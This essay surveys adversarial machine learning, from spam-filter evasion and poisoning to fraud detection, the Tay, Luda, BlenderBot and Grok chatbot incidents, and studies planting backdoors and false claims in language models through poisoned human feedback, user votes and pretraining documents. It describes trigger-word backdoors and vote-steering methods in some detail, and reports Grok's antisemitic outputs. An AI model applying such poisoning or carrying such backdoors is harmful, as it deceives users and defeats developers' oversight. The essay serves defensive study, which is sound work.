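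Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues (2004) pointed out in *Adversarial Classification* that the usual methods for handling concept drift don't cover opponents who adapt, because they let the data change over time but not in response to the classifier. Releasing a retrained spam filter prompts spammers to change their messages, whereas retraining a shop's sales forecast has no effect on the weather. A 2018 paper, also titled *Adversarial classification*, gives an example from payments, where fraudsters find that one huge transaction is likely to raise an alarm and switch to smaller, more frequent ones.

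### The spammer's side of the game

Dalvi and colleagues treat spam filtering as a game in which the filter and the spammer each have gains and losses. In one of their tests, the filter earns 1 point for each message it sorts correctly, loses 1 for each spam message it lets through, and loses 10 for each normal message it blocks. The spammer earns 20 points for each spam message that gets through and loses 1 for each word added to disguise it, so a disguise is worth using only if it takes fewer than 20 words.

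The filter uses naive Bayes, a simple method that gives each word a score:

score = ln(share of spam containing the word / share of normal mail containing it)

The filter blocks a message when its words' scores add up to more than a threshold. A word found in 20% of spam and 1% of normal mail scores about 3, and a word found in 1% of spam and 20% of normal mail scores about −3. If a spam message is 8 points over the threshold, adding three words of the second kind brings it 1 point below. In a separate tally of the spammer's payoff, the spammer loses 3 points for adding the words and gains 20 for getting the message through.

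Dalvi and colleagues then built a filter that accounts for disguised spam. For each incoming message, it finds the spam messages that a spammer would have turned into this one and adds up their probabilities. Each added word is a disadvantage to the spammer, who therefore stops adding words as soon as the message passes. This makes a message suspicious if it passes by a small margin because of a few words strongly associated with normal mail. They tested both filters on 2,412 normal messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spam messages.

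| Filter | Spammer's disguise | Spam missed | Normal messages blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | None | 94 | 2 |
| Ordinary | Added words | 481 | 2 |
| Expects disguises | Added words | 93 | 0 |
| Ordinary | Synonyms | 408 | 2 |
| Expects disguises | Synonyms | 164 | 1 |

The second filter also blocked fewer normal messages. If spammers disguise nearly everything, a message that looks mildly like undisguised spam probably isn't spam.

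These results are a best case, because the filter was given the spammer's exact costs, and the spammer knew the filter's weights but assumed that it made no allowance for disguises. The filter's calculation would no longer fit a spammer who added two more words than necessary. *Detecting Adversarial Advertisements in the Wild* (Sculley, Otey and colleagues, 2011) describes Google's system for blocking harmful ads and says that modeling motivated adversaries accurately in the real world is problematic.

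Dalvi and colleagues also let the two sides take turns for more than ten rounds. The two sides never reached a stable state, and the filter's results alternated between two levels. In one round, spammers add the words that the filter most strongly associates with normal mail. The next filter trains on that spam and learns to treat those words as signs of spam, so spammers drop them. The words then appear only in normal mail, and the filter after that treats them as signs of normal mail again. This happens partly because each new filter trains only on the latest round's mail. A filter that also trained on older mail would probably keep some of what it had learned about those words, but it would react more slowly to new tricks.

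The same cycle makes old checkpoints a poor guide to how much a filter degrades without retraining. Spammers adapt to the current filter, so one from last spring may catch some of today's spam simply because nobody is trying to get past it any more. If a company keeps 1% of users on the old version for comparison, that version can look better than it would if everyone used it again, which makes retraining seem less valuable than it is.

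Opponents also react to changes unrelated to the model. *Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018), an overview by a Google anti-abuse researcher, reports that as the price of bitcoin rose past $10,000 in late 2017, many attackers tried to mine it on Google's cloud computers without paying, using stolen cards, hijacked accounts and the free tier.

### Evasion and poisoning

All the tricks described so far are evasion, which means changing an input so that the current model misjudges it. In an example Bursztein gives, a spammer noticed that when the same attachment appeared several times in a message, Gmail displayed only the last one. The spammer then put the names of many reputable websites in a part that readers never saw.

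Attackers poison a filter by corrupting its training data so that the next model lets bad messages through or blocks good ones. A filter that never retrains can't be poisoned after its release, but spammers have unlimited time to find ways around it. Hourly updates close such gaps much sooner, but they also let corrupted data affect users within an hour.

### Poisoning a spam filter with correctly labelled spam

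Nelson, Barreno and colleagues, in *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter* (2008), tested poisoning on SpamBayes, a free filter with over 700,000 downloads. They assumed that an organisation retrains the filter periodically, for example weekly, on all the mail it receives, and that the attacker can only send mail. The planted messages are spam and are labelled as spam in the training data, so checking the labels would not reveal the attack.

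SpamBayes gives each word a score between 0, for normal mail, and 1, for spam:

score = share of spam containing the word / (share of spam containing it + share of normal mail containing it)

Suppose the training data has 1,000 spam and 1,000 normal messages, and the word "invoice" appears in 10 of the spam messages and 200 of the normal ones. Its spam score is 1%/(1% + 20%), or 0.05. An attacker then sends 100 spam messages containing "invoice". The word now appears in 110 of 1,100 spam messages, or 10%, so its score rises to 10%/(10% + 20%), or 0.33. It still counts in a message's favour, but much less than before.

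The scores of rare words change much more. A surname that appears in two normal messages and no spam starts with a score of 0. After 100 planted messages containing it, its score is 9.1%/(9.1% + 0.2%), or 0.98. SpamBayes pulls the scores of rarely seen words towards a neutral value, but this has little effect once a word has appeared 100 times. The filter judges a message by at most 150 words, those with scores furthest from neutral, so a message full of names and technical terms can now look like spam.

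Nelson and colleagues trained the filter on 10,000 messages from a public collection, half of them spam, and planted extra messages filled with a long list of common words. When the planted messages made up 1% of the training messages, the filter misclassified 36% of normal mail. The researchers judged that most users would gain nothing from keeping the filter on at that point.

The planted messages were only 1% of the training messages but made up roughly three quarters of the text, because each contained up to 90,000 words. This estimate is based on the 2% case, in which the planted mail had 6.4 times as many words as all the original mail. A limit on the length of training messages would have blocked this version of the attack.

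A second attack aimed at a single message, such as a competitor's bid for a contract. The planted spam contained words the attacker expected to find in the bid, such as the competitor's name and products. With 300 planted messages and 30% of the words guessed correctly, 60% of the target messages no longer reached the inbox as normal mail. The test had only 20 targets, so that means 12 messages. (The paper gives the 300 as 16% of the original 5,000 training messages, but they are 6%.)

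### Rejecting examples that do harm

Nelson and colleagues proposed a defence called Reject On Negative Impact, which tests each new message before the filter trains on it:

1. The program draws 20 training messages and 50 test messages at random from the existing mail.
2. It trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the same 20 plus the new message.
3. It counts how many more test messages the second filter gets wrong.
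4. It repeats this with five random draws, averages the results, and rejects the new message if the harm is above a cut-off.

Each test set had about 25 normal messages. A planted message full of common words reduced the number of these sorted correctly by at least 6.8 on average, while ordinary spam reduced it by at most 4.4. A cut-off between those two figures rejected every planted message and no ordinary spam.

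But this trial included only 120 ordinary spam messages, and a training set of 20 messages exaggerates the influence of any single one. An attacker who spread the words over many short messages might stay below the cut-off. The defence also requires ten training runs for every message, which is feasible for a program that counts words but not for a large neural network.

The defense failed completely against the attack on a single message, because the targeted message hasn't arrived yet and so isn't in the test set. Other tests on stored examples have the same gap. Bursztein recommends a "golden dataset" of known attacks and normal content that every new classifier must sort correctly before release. It would catch widespread damage to a filter, but not damage to how the filter handles a kind of message that nobody had thought to include.

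Nelson and colleagues also tried moving the filter's cut-offs after an attack, since planted messages raise the scores of spam as well as normal mail. With the new cut-offs, the filter never classified normal mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as "unsure", even when planted messages were only 1% of the training data.

SpamBayes stores only counts, so an administrator who identifies the planted messages can subtract their counts and restore the filter exactly. With a newer system that uses a neural network, the company would have to roll back to an earlier version.

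### What Google and Facebook disclosed

Gmail's users help train its filter by marking messages as spam or not spam. Bursztein writes that Google regularly sees some of the most advanced spammer groups report huge numbers of spam messages as "not spam". Google counted at least four large attempts to do this between late November 2017 and early 2018. Bursztein doesn't say whether any worked.

The SpamBayes formula shows why false reports are useful to attackers, although Gmail combines several models and would not respond so simply. Suppose "casino" appears in 200 of 1,000 spam messages and 10 of 1,000 normal ones, which gives it a score of 0.95. If attackers get 100 of those spam messages recorded as normal, the word appears in 100 of 900 spam messages and 110 of 1,100 normal ones, and its score falls to 0.53. The score changes more than it did for "invoice" because each false report moves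 a message from the spam count to the normal count.

Attackers also use reports and ratings to harm other people. In 2017, users of the forum 4chan left thousands of one-star ratings for CNN's app to lower its ranking. Bursztein advises companies not to let reports lead directly to penalties. He also advises them not to assume that the owner of a photo with hundreds of fake likes bought them, since attackers add fake likes to innocent people's content to cover their tracks or to get those people punished.

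*Facebook Immune System* (Stein, Chen and Mangla, 2011) describes how Facebook checked its users' actions for abuse as they happened. By March 2011, the system was making 25 billion checks a day. The paper divides the contest between Facebook and an attacker into four phases. In the first, an attack begins and runs unnoticed. In the second, Facebook detects it and prepares a response. In the third, the response is in place and the attack no longer works, but the attacker may not know this yet. In the fourth, the attacker notices and changes the method, and the cycle starts again. Attackers profit during the first two phases, so Facebook tried to shorten those and lengthen the other two.

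In one case, phishers sent messages with predictable subject lines from hijacked accounts. When Facebook filtered the text, the phishers inserted punctuation, formatting codes and images. Facebook then used reports from recipients and the network addresses the messages came from. The phishers could continue only by sending through networks of infected computers, which was harder than changing a subject line. Stein and colleagues say this ended the attack, but similar ones happen all the time.

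Because of this cycle, Facebook often preferred a model that was ready sooner to a more accurate one. If an attack affects 1,000 people today and 100,000 tomorrow, a model that wrongly flags 2% of them today makes 20 mistakes, while one that wrongly flags 1% tomorrow makes 1,000. In one phishing attack, Facebook's system didn't detect the problem until the eighth hour, when the number of messages per hour had already grown rapidly.

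### Fraud labels that exist only for some payments

Spam filters get quick reports from users, but most labels for card payments arrive slowly. *Credit Card Fraud Detection* (Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues, 2017) describes the process, based on an industrial partner's system. A model scores every authorised payment and sends the riskiest to investigators, who phone the cardholders. Their answers come quickly but cover very few payments. The system labels the rest only when the cardholder disputes the charge, or records them as genuine by default after enough time has passed, for example a month.

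Suppose a bank handles 100,000 payments a day, of which 200 are fraudulent. Its investigators check 100 alerts and confirm 60 frauds. The bank learns of the other 140 only if cardholders report them. If 40 of those go unnoticed each day, they enter the training data as genuine payments.

Then a gang finds a type of payment that the model scores as safe and makes 50 of them a day, none of which reach the investigators. The bank retrains every night, but if disputes take a month to process, it retrains 30 times before any of the gang's 1,500 payments are labelled as fraud. The share of alerts that turn out to be fraud stays at 60% throughout. Dal Pozzolo and colleagues recommend this share as the main measure because investigators can check so few alerts. When the labels arrive, the payments that cardholders didn't notice will be marked as legitimate, and the model will learn from them that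 this type of payment is safe.

This is worse than the delayed feedback in ad systems, because the model's own scores determine which labels arrive early. Investigators' labels are also a skewed sample, since they come only from cards that already looked suspicious. In the example they cover only about 0.1% of each day's payments, so they would have little effect on a model trained on all the labels together. Dal Pozzolo, Boracchi and colleagues (2015) trained one model on the investigators' labels and another on the delayed ones, then combined their outputs. On two real datasets, this method found substantially more fraud among the alerts than pooling the labels did. They attribute the gain to faster reactions to drift, though neither model can learn from a fraud that nobody has examined.

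Payments that the bank refuses are missing as well. Nobody can dispute a payment that never went through, so the bank may not learn whether it was genuine. To measure how often a rule blocked something legitimate, Facebook's engineers could set aside a small group of users for whom the system recorded its decision but took no action. They could then see, for example, whether people actually rejected the friend requests that the model had classified as unwanted.

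A bank could do the same with refused payments. If it would normally refuse 1,000 a day, averaging $100 each, and lets a random 1% through, it learns whether ten payments a day were fraudulent. If 80% of them are, the test costs $800 a day, and after a month the bank knows the true share of fraud among refused payments to within about 5 percentage points. Most banks would be reluctant to explain this test to customers, even if they refunded every loss.

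Google's models sorted ads by their estimated chance of being harmful, and expert reviewers checked some from every level, including ads that the models considered safe. Google knew how likely it was to pick each ad, so it could correct for the uneven sampling, as in inverse propensity scoring. Sculley and colleagues report that combining the sampling for training, enforcement and measurement increased the reviewers' effective impact by 50%, compared with drawing a separate sample for each.

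### What each defence costs the opponent

An attacker will continue as long as a new trick earns more than it costs:

profit = earnings per hour × hours until blocked − cost of the trick

If a trick costs an attacker $100 to develop, earns $50 an hour and works for eight hours, the attacker makes a profit of $300. If the company blocks it after an hour, the attacker loses $50. Defences can shorten the time a trick works, lower its hourly earnings or raise its development cost.

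| Defence | How it hurts the opponent | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Fast retraining | Each trick earns money for less time | Poisoned data also takes effect sooner |
| Signals that are expensive to fake | Each new attempt needs new computers, addresses or trusted accounts | Attackers can hijack real ones |
| Trust weights for reporters | False reports count only after a record of honest ones | Reports from new, honest users count for little |
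| Limits per account | Large attacks need many accounts | It creates a market in fake accounts |
| Slow or hidden responses | Attackers can't tell which version worked | Users blocked by mistake may not find out |
| Human review | The trick must also fool an expert | Experts are expensive |

All the disclosures described here date from 2018 or earlier, when rewriting a scam convincingly took human effort or a crude program. A language model can produce thousands of fluent versions for very little money. If the cost of the trick in the example falls from $100 to $1, blocking it within an hour leaves a profit of $49, and the company would have to block it within about a minute to eliminate that profit. Filters that rely on wording would suffer most, since a language model can make every message different and avoid the clumsy phrasing that used to give spam away. Language models don't make bank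 accounts, phone numbers or network addresses cheaper, so that kind of evidence should matter more.

In 2011, Stein and colleagues were already selecting features for how hard they were for an attacker to detect and change, as well as for how much they improved accuracy. The best signals come from behavior the attack requires. Google detected the bitcoin miners because mining uses a cloud computer very differently from ordinary work, and a miner who hid this by mining less would also earn less.

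Even signals that are hard to fake have limits. Facebook's earlier phishing models relied heavily on network addresses and the distance between successive logins, so attackers began logging in through other people's computers. Malware on the victim's own computer avoids both signals. Facebook also gave suspicious accounts a puzzle that is easy for people and hard for programs. Koobface, a malicious program, showed the puzzle to the computer's owner and warned that the machine would shut down unless they solved it, and many people did.

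Limits on reporters reduce how much each account can influence the filter. In the "casino" example, 100 false reports from five accounts lower the score from 0.95 to 0.53. If the filter accepts only two reports per account, ten get through and the score falls only to 0.91. The spammer would then need 50 accounts for the same effect. Bursztein also suggests giving a reporter's contributions less weight as their number grows. But he calls the widespread use of such limits a major reason for the black market in accounts. Facebook tried to make those accounts less valuable by detecting them early, since a fake account that lasts a day can earn far less than one that lasts a year.

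Companies can make it harder for attackers to learn by hiding their responses. On Facebook, a suspected phishing account could still see the messages it had sent, but the intended victims could not. Bursztein recommends returning as little information as possible, for example by not showing error codes or confidence scores, and delaying what is returned. A spammer who learns after two days that a message failed can test far fewer versions than one who learns at once. Hiding blocks also harms honest users, who can't appeal a block they don't know about.

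Human review is the strongest protection against false labels. Google tried cheap crowdsourced reviewers for its ads, but their labels weren't good enough, so it trained its own experts and had senior reviewers recheck a sample of their decisions. The experts could also write rules by hand and deploy them within minutes of finding a new kind of attack. Sculley and colleagues, who came from machine learning, were surprised by how precise these rules were. The rules provided less than 4% of the system's total effect, and Google removed them automatically once they stopped working. Retrained models had to pass accuracy tests on held-out data before release, so the rules let Google respond quickly without rushing out a new model.

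### Whether defenders hold their ground

Companies' own figures suggest they have at least kept abuse within limits. Facebook said spam had fallen to less than 4% of messages and affected fewer than 0.5% of users, according to The Next Web's *Facebook's cyber security system checks 650,000 actions every second*. ClickZ's *Google Removing More 'Bad Ads' From Platforms* reports Google's claim that it had halved the number of bad ads shown in 2011 and disabled more than 130 million.

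Neither claim is strong evidence. The number of disabled ads rises when detection improves, but also when attacks increase. A count of spam on a network may leave out messages that the filter missed and nobody reported. Google's estimate of bad ads could be more reliable, since its experts also reviewed ads that the models had classified as safe, but ClickZ doesn't say how Google arrived at the number.

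Practitioners were less confident. Zdziarski (2008), in *Is your spam filter really adaptive?*, recalls that when filters that learned from users' mail became popular, most people in the field believed the filters would fight spam for them. Instead, he writes, the work had degenerated into a cat-and-mouse game between spammers and filter authors. Bursztein describes underground services that test malicious files against every antivirus program and sell disguises with a warranty. The warranty suggests that evasion was reliable enough to sell, but also that attackers found it hard enough to pay for help.

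Prices on these markets would be a better measure of the defences than the number of blocked messages. If an account that can still send messages goes from 10 cents to a dollar, a spammer who needs 10,000 accounts pays $10,000 instead of $1,000, and some campaigns become unprofitable. Higher demand during a spam boom could also raise the price, even if the filter has not improved. A company could separate the two effects by comparing prices before and after a specific change to its defences.

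## When users teach a chatbot directly

People who attack a chatbot usually want to control what it says, whereas spammers want a filter to misjudge their messages. Users can change a chatbot's output in four ways, only one of which involves its weights. When an attack succeeds, though, news reports often say that users "taught" the chatbot to be racist.

If a user falsely tells a chatbot that the town library has burned down, the chatbot may repeat the claim until the conversation ends, because the model receives the whole conversation as input for each reply. This is an *echo*. If the user also posts the claim on a public website, the chatbot's software may find the post and add it to the input when somebody else asks about the library, which is *retrieval*. The software may also save a note about the fire and use it in later conversations with the same user, which is *stored memory*. The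 company may also train the model on the conversation, or on the user's vote for a reply. This *changes the weights*, and the model could then repeat the claim to anyone.

| Route | Who may see the effect | How the company can undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Echo | People reading that conversation | End the conversation |
| Retrieval | Anyone whose question brings up the post | Remove the post or stop searching that site |
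| Stored memory | Usually the same user | Delete the note |
| Changed weights | Every user | Return to an earlier checkpoint or retrain |

A company has to know how users influenced the chatbot before it can fix the problem. Restoring last month's weights won't remove a public post, and if the weights have already changed, deleting the post won't repair them.

### Tay, March 2016

Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot that imitated a 19-year-old American woman, on Twitter on 23 March 2016. According to Fortune (2016), Microsoft had trained it on anonymised public data and would record its conversations to tailor replies to specific people. Within about 16 hours Tay had posted more than 96,000 tweets, some of which praised Hitler or insulted women and minorities, and Microsoft took it offline.

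The public record supports much less than the common claim that trolls retrained Tay's model. *TayTweets with Trolls*, from Harvard's D3 institute, gives a version of that claim, describing a bot that used people's responses to refine its conversational model.

If a user told Tay to "repeat after me", it posted whatever the user wrote next. Zeus News reports that many of the nastiest tweets were copies of what users had written. Nobody outside Microsoft knows whether engineers built this function in or the model picked it up in training. The flyingpenguin blog post *Repeat After Me* argues that it was a leftover rule from ALICE, an open-source chatbot library. Microsoft never confirmed this, but Tay's prepared answers about Eric Garner, whom police killed in New York in 2014, show that it had some hand-written rules.

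The repeat function doesn't explain all of Tay's offensive tweets. When a user asked whether the Holocaust had happened, Tay answered "It was made up". Retraining could have caused this, but so could earlier messages in the conversation or the public text that Tay had learned from before its release, which may well have included Holocaust denial. Tay was posting about 100 tweets a minute. If one in a thousand was offensive without help from trolls, that would still be about 96 tweets, more than enough for screenshots that seem to show a bot getting worse through the day. Better evidence of retraining would be a rise in offensive replies to people who had written nothing offensive, but nobody seems to have published such a count.

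Microsoft's statements support different explanations. Fortune (2016) reported that the company first wrote, "As it learns, some of its responses are inappropriate," which fits the common account that Tay learned from its users. But a spokesperson blamed a coordinated effort to abuse Tay's "commenting skills", according to eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, which sounds more like abuse of the repeat function. On 25 March Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, wrote that a subset of people had made a coordinated attack on a vulnerability in Tay. He didn't describe the vulnerability, and the company never has. "Vulnerability" would be an odd word for learning from conversations, which Microsoft had advertised as the point of Tay.

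Even the advertising left it unclear whether conversations changed Tay's weights. Walker (2016), writing in Reason magazine, quotes a developer's boast that the more you talked to Tay, the smarter she got about how to speak to *you*. Notes about individual users would be enough for that. Tay's echoes of users are well documented and stored memory was part of the design, but a change to the weights within those 16 hours is only a possibility.

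Microsoft accidentally put Tay back online on 30 March during testing. It posted about smoking drugs in front of the police, then got stuck tweeting "You are too fast, please take a rest" several times a second. The tweets mentioned Tay's own username, so it was probably replying to itself, and they appeared in the feeds of more than 200,000 followers. This happened because a test system could post to the live account, not because of trolls or anything Tay had learned.

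Microsoft already had a similar chatbot in China, called XiaoIce. Lee wrote that some 40 million people used it, while Fortune had put the number at 15 million two days earlier. By either count, it had talked to a huge number of people for a long time without ending up like Tay. That doesn't mean its engineers had solved the problem, because many of its conversations were private. An offensive reply that one person sees rarely becomes news, and there is no audience to encourage users to provoke another. XiaoIce did give at least one answer that got it removed from a service. In 2017 Tencent took it off the messaging service QQ after it told users that its Chinese dream was to go to America.

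### Luda and BlenderBot 3

In December 2020, the South Korean start-up Scatter Lab released Lee Luda, a chatbot with the persona of a 20-year-old student. Scatter Lab withdrew Luda about three weeks later, after users published the chatbot's hostile replies about lesbians and disabled people. The company apologised and said that the replies didn't reflect its views.

Much of what Luda wrote came from people who had never talked to it, although the incident resembled Tay's. South Korea's privacy regulator found in April 2021 that Scatter Lab had trained Luda on 9.4 billion messages from about 600,000 users of its other apps, which analysed people's chats with their partners. Luda then picked its replies from about 100 million sentences written by women in their twenties. Its replies therefore depended mainly on training before the release and on a form of retrieval that drew on private messages.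 Users could get an offensive reply by asking a leading question, without first teaching Luda to say it. The regulator fined the company about 100 million won (roughly $90,000) for its use of the data.

Meta was much more open about how its chatbot worked. Shuster, Xu and colleagues (2022), in *BlenderBot 3*, describe a model with 175 billion weights that adults in the United States could talk to on a public website. For each message, the program does the following:

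1. The model decides whether to search the internet and whether to consult its stored memories.
2. If it needs a search, it writes a query, and a search engine returns documents. The model copies a relevant passage from them.
3. If it needs a memory, it picks one from the store. A user who writes that their cat is black may produce the memory "I have a black cat."
4. The model writes a reply using the conversation and whatever the earlier steps found.

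Echo, retrieval and stored memory were therefore all active from the first day, but the fourth route was not. Shuster and colleagues planned to train on users' conversations in large, separate batches, and noted in a footnote that "the model is not updated online."

Within days, reporters got BlenderBot to repeat antisemitic conspiracy theories and to claim that Donald Trump was still president. Since the weights hadn't changed, these replies must have come from the original training, the reporters' own prompts or web pages the chatbot found. Meta left the site running and reported that users had flagged 0.11% of 260,000 replies, or about 290, as inappropriate. Users who agree with a conspiracy theory won't flag it, so the true number of inappropriate replies was probably higher.

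### Finding trolls in the feedback

Meta also studied what would happen once it trained on users' feedback. *Learning from data in the mixed adversarial non-adversarial case* (2022) trains a classifier to tell safe messages from unsafe ones, using labels from both helpers, who label honestly, and trolls, who don't. In the main tests, half of the users are trolls.

| Training data | Error rate |
|---|---|
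| Helpers only, with the full amount of data | 4% |
| Helpers and trolls, after removing all the trolls' data | 8% |
| Helpers and trolls, with trolls who only mark unsafe messages as safe | 21% |
| Helpers and trolls, with trolls who reverse labels of both kinds | 31% |

Removing every troll leaves the error at 8%, above the original 4%, because it also removes half of the data. The 8% is a best case, since it assumes that the company knows exactly who the trolls are.

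To find the trolls, the researchers compared each label with the predictions of a model trained on other people's data. They could discard single labels that looked wrong, or judge each user by all of their labels together. Judging users worked best in most settings. Suppose the model disagrees with a helper on 15% of labels and with a troll on 85%. One disagreement may be the model's mistake, but over 20 labels the model will disagree with a helper about three times and with a troll about 17 times.

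The method works only if trolls behave badly most of the time. Someone who labels 19 messages honestly and lies about the one that matters looks like a helper. The comparison model also learns from data that includes trolls, so it becomes less reliable as the share of trolls grows.

### Grok, July 2025

On 8 July 2025 Grok, a chatbot that Elon Musk's company xAI runs on the social network X, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". A few days later xAI apologised. In a statement quoted in iHeart's *Musk's Grok AI Chatbot Issues Apology For Antisemitic Posts* (2025), the company blamed an update to the code that prepares Grok's input and said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". It said that for 16 hours old code had made Grok "susceptible to existing X user posts", including extremist ones, and that it had since removed that code.

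One of the instructions in the old code told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct", according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre. The instructions led the bot to mirror the tone of the posts it read, according to The Decoder's report on the apology. xAI had also deliberately changed its published instructions over the 4 July weekend, telling Grok not to avoid politically incorrect claims, according to *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025).

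By xAI's account, users influenced Grok through its input, when it echoed or retrieved what they wrote, and the company's instructions made the effect much worse. No outsider could check this, and a company has an interest in blaming a few lines of code instead of its main product. But the explanation fits the speed of the repair, since xAI didn't need to train a new model. Grok's weights still mattered, because a model can imitate extremists fluently only if it has learned how they write. Czopek also thinks that Grok's training probably played a part.

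The week after the incident, xAI reported that its newer model, Grok 4, had searched the web when people asked for its surname and found the viral posts about "MechaHitler". A chatbot's output had become public text, and the next model retrieved it and treated it as a fact about itself. Feedback loops of this kind don't require training on users' data.

### Corrupting the preference data

None of these incidents shows users changing a chatbot's weights after release. The evidence that they could do so comes from experiments.

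Many developers train chatbots with reinforcement learning from human feedback. Human raters compare two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to score answers the way the raters would, and further training pushes the chatbot towards answers with high scores. *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback* (Rando and Tramèr, 2023) examines what a dishonest rater could do. The rater adds a secret word to some harmful requests and marks the more harmful answer as the better one. The aim is to create a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger, in this case the secret word.

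They simulated this on a public set of about 42,500 rated conversations, using Llama 2 models with 7 and 13 billion weights. Without corrupted data, the smaller reward model preferred the safer answer in 73% of test pairs. After they corrupted 212 of the conversations (0.5%), it did so in only 42% of pairs that contained the secret word, and after they corrupted 5%, in 28%. Accuracy on ordinary prompts stayed at about 74%, so a normal test would not have revealed the problem.

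The chatbot was much harder to corrupt than the reward model. The backdoor appeared in its answers only when the rater had corrupted about 5% of the data, or 2,100 conversations. This is probably because, with few corrupted prompts, the chatbot rarely produces a harmful answer for the faulty reward model to reward. Similarly, Kuaishou's recommender got almost no reward for new videos because it rarely suggested them. Corrupting 3% of the data was enough when the attack was limited to the topic of murder or when the reinforcement learning ran twice over the data.

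Rando and Tramèr thought 5% might be impractical for a real attacker. They also assumed that nobody checked the ratings and that the developer used the same prompts in both phases. Without those assumptions, the attack might be even harder. But they used old conversations from other models, and an attacker who could talk to the actual model might choose more effective prompts.

### Planting claims with votes

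Many chatbots let users vote on replies, and developers use these votes in training. OpenAI partly blamed the votes for an update that made GPT-4o flatter its users. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) tested whether votes could also plant false claims in a model.

The attacker controls only the prompt and the vote. The model writes every answer, so the attacker can't vote for one that never appears. Voting for an answer that the model always gives changes little, because there is nothing left to learn. Votes have the most effect when two answers are roughly equally likely, so the attacker uses prompts that make the false claim one of the two, then votes for it whenever it appears.

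In the main tests, the researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion weights, on 2,000 votes, 200 of them from the attacker. They then asked the model about the claim in the ordinary way. The table shows how often it chose or produced the attacker's version.

| What the attacker planted | Multiple-choice questions | Open questions |
|---|---|---|
| Facts about a made-up animal | 51% to 65%, up from 5% | No clear effect |
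| False financial news | 81%, up from 34% | No clear effect |
| An insecure way of writing code | 53% | 60% |

The multiple-choice results overstate the attack's effect. With two options, 53% is about what guessing would give, and for the made-up animal the votes mostly moved the model from firmly correct answers to guessing. When the model had to answer in its own words, the false claims about the animal and the news hardly ever appeared in tests with up to 5,000 votes, 40% of them from the attacker. When the attacker cast 5,000 of 10,000 votes, these claims appeared in 16% of answers.

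The code result is more worrying because it held when the model wrote freely. Hillel and colleagues suggest that it is easier to make a model prefer something it already knows how to do than to make it believe something new. That fits the limits of voting, since insecure code of this kind is common in public programs. Scores on a general knowledge test barely changed after any of the attacks, so a company that checked only overall ability would have approved the update.

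A second training method, which learns from pairs of answers instead of single votes, was less vulnerable. The planted claim appeared in about 11% of multiple-choice answers and 5% of open ones. Both rates are far below the first method's 51%, although the paper calls the results comparable. Hillel and colleagues tested no defences and acknowledge that commercial systems may have safeguards they couldn't evaluate.

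### Whether the share or the number matters

The danger of these attacks depends on whether the number of votes an attacker needs grows with the size of the dataset. If an attacker needs 5% of the data, attacking a company with 10 million votes takes 500,000 of them, but if a few hundred are enough at any scale, a single determined person could do it.

Rando and Tramèr always used a dataset of the same size, so the share and the number of corrupted conversations rose together. They thought the share mattered more, because training twice on 3% corrupted data produced a weaker backdoor than training once on 5%, but the second pass only repeated the same conversations. Hillel and colleagues varied the share and the number separately. With 100 planted votes among 10,000 ordinary ones, the model still chose the false financial news in 73% of multiple-choice answers. The researchers argue that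 ordinary votes do little to oppose the false claim because they concern other subjects.

Rare words in a spam filter are vulnerable for the same reason. Meta's method of finding trolls compares each user with others, so it has nothing to compare a user's votes with when nobody else has voted on a made-up animal. Limiting how many votes one account can cast on the same subject might work better, though attackers can buy accounts.

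### How few documents are enough

The largest test of this question, *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, October 2025), concerned documents on the web instead of votes. In this joint study by the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, the researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion weights, and gave the larger models proportionally more text. Each training set contained 100, 250 or 500 planted documents that linked a trigger phrase to gibberish.

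The researchers measured success by perplexity, which is higher when text is harder to predict. An increase of 50 after the trigger meant the output had visibly broken down. With 250 documents, the increase exceeded 200 for every model size, but the attack didn't work on any model with 100. The 13-billion-weight model was vulnerable even though it was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016% of the larger model's training text.

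Smaller experiments gave similar results. Souly and colleagues continued training an existing model with planted text that made it switch from English to German after a trigger. Success depended on the number of planted examples, with little effect from their share of the training data. Bunching many planted examples into one training batch made the attack less efficient, possibly because the model needs a certain number of separate training steps on them. They also fine-tuned a Llama model to refuse harmful requests except after a trigger. Increasing the clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples barely changed the number of planted examples required.

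Further training on clean text gradually weakened the German backdoor. The speed depended on how the researchers had planted it, but they had too few cases to explain why. Other defences are filtering documents before training and searching the finished model for hidden triggers. Gibberish is easy to filter out, but fluent text is much harder.

Anthropic describes the behaviours in the study as simple and low-stakes, and it is unclear whether the result holds for larger models or more harmful behaviour. The researchers also didn't put their pretrained models through the later training that turns a language model into a chatbot, so they couldn't say whether the backdoors would survive it.

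Work from 2026 suggests that both limits matter. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) tested backdoors in models that act as agents, and put the models through all the later training. When planted text made up 0.1% of the training data, the trigger worked on 20% of prompts, counting a prompt if any of 32 attempts succeeded. At 0.01%, it worked on at most 1.4%. In a training set of 15 billion tokens, the size the paper pairs with its smallest model, 0.01% is 1.5 million tokens, over three times what was enough to make models produce gibberish. The lower-rate results are rough because each comes from a single training run. *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning* (2026) found that a model's sensitivity to planted text depends on its size and on how far its training has progressed, so the number of documents needed may not be as constant as it seemed.

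Planted text can shift a model's opinions without a trigger. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) planted comments in public discussions to make small models favour one of two named entities. In a model with 65 million weights, comments making up 0.1% of the training text raised the preference for the favoured entity from 55% to 74%. Training the model to follow instructions cut this gain from 18.6 percentage points to 7.4, or 40% of its original size. Models with 709 million and 1.3 billion weights kept less than 15% of their gains. Commercial chatbots are far larger, but nobody has shown that the effect keeps shrinking at their size.

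Anthropic argues that poisoning somewhat favours the defender, because the attacker has to plant the text first and the company can then inspect both the data and the trained model. That advantage depends on having time for these inspections, and a company that trains every night on what its users wrote during the day would have only a few hours.

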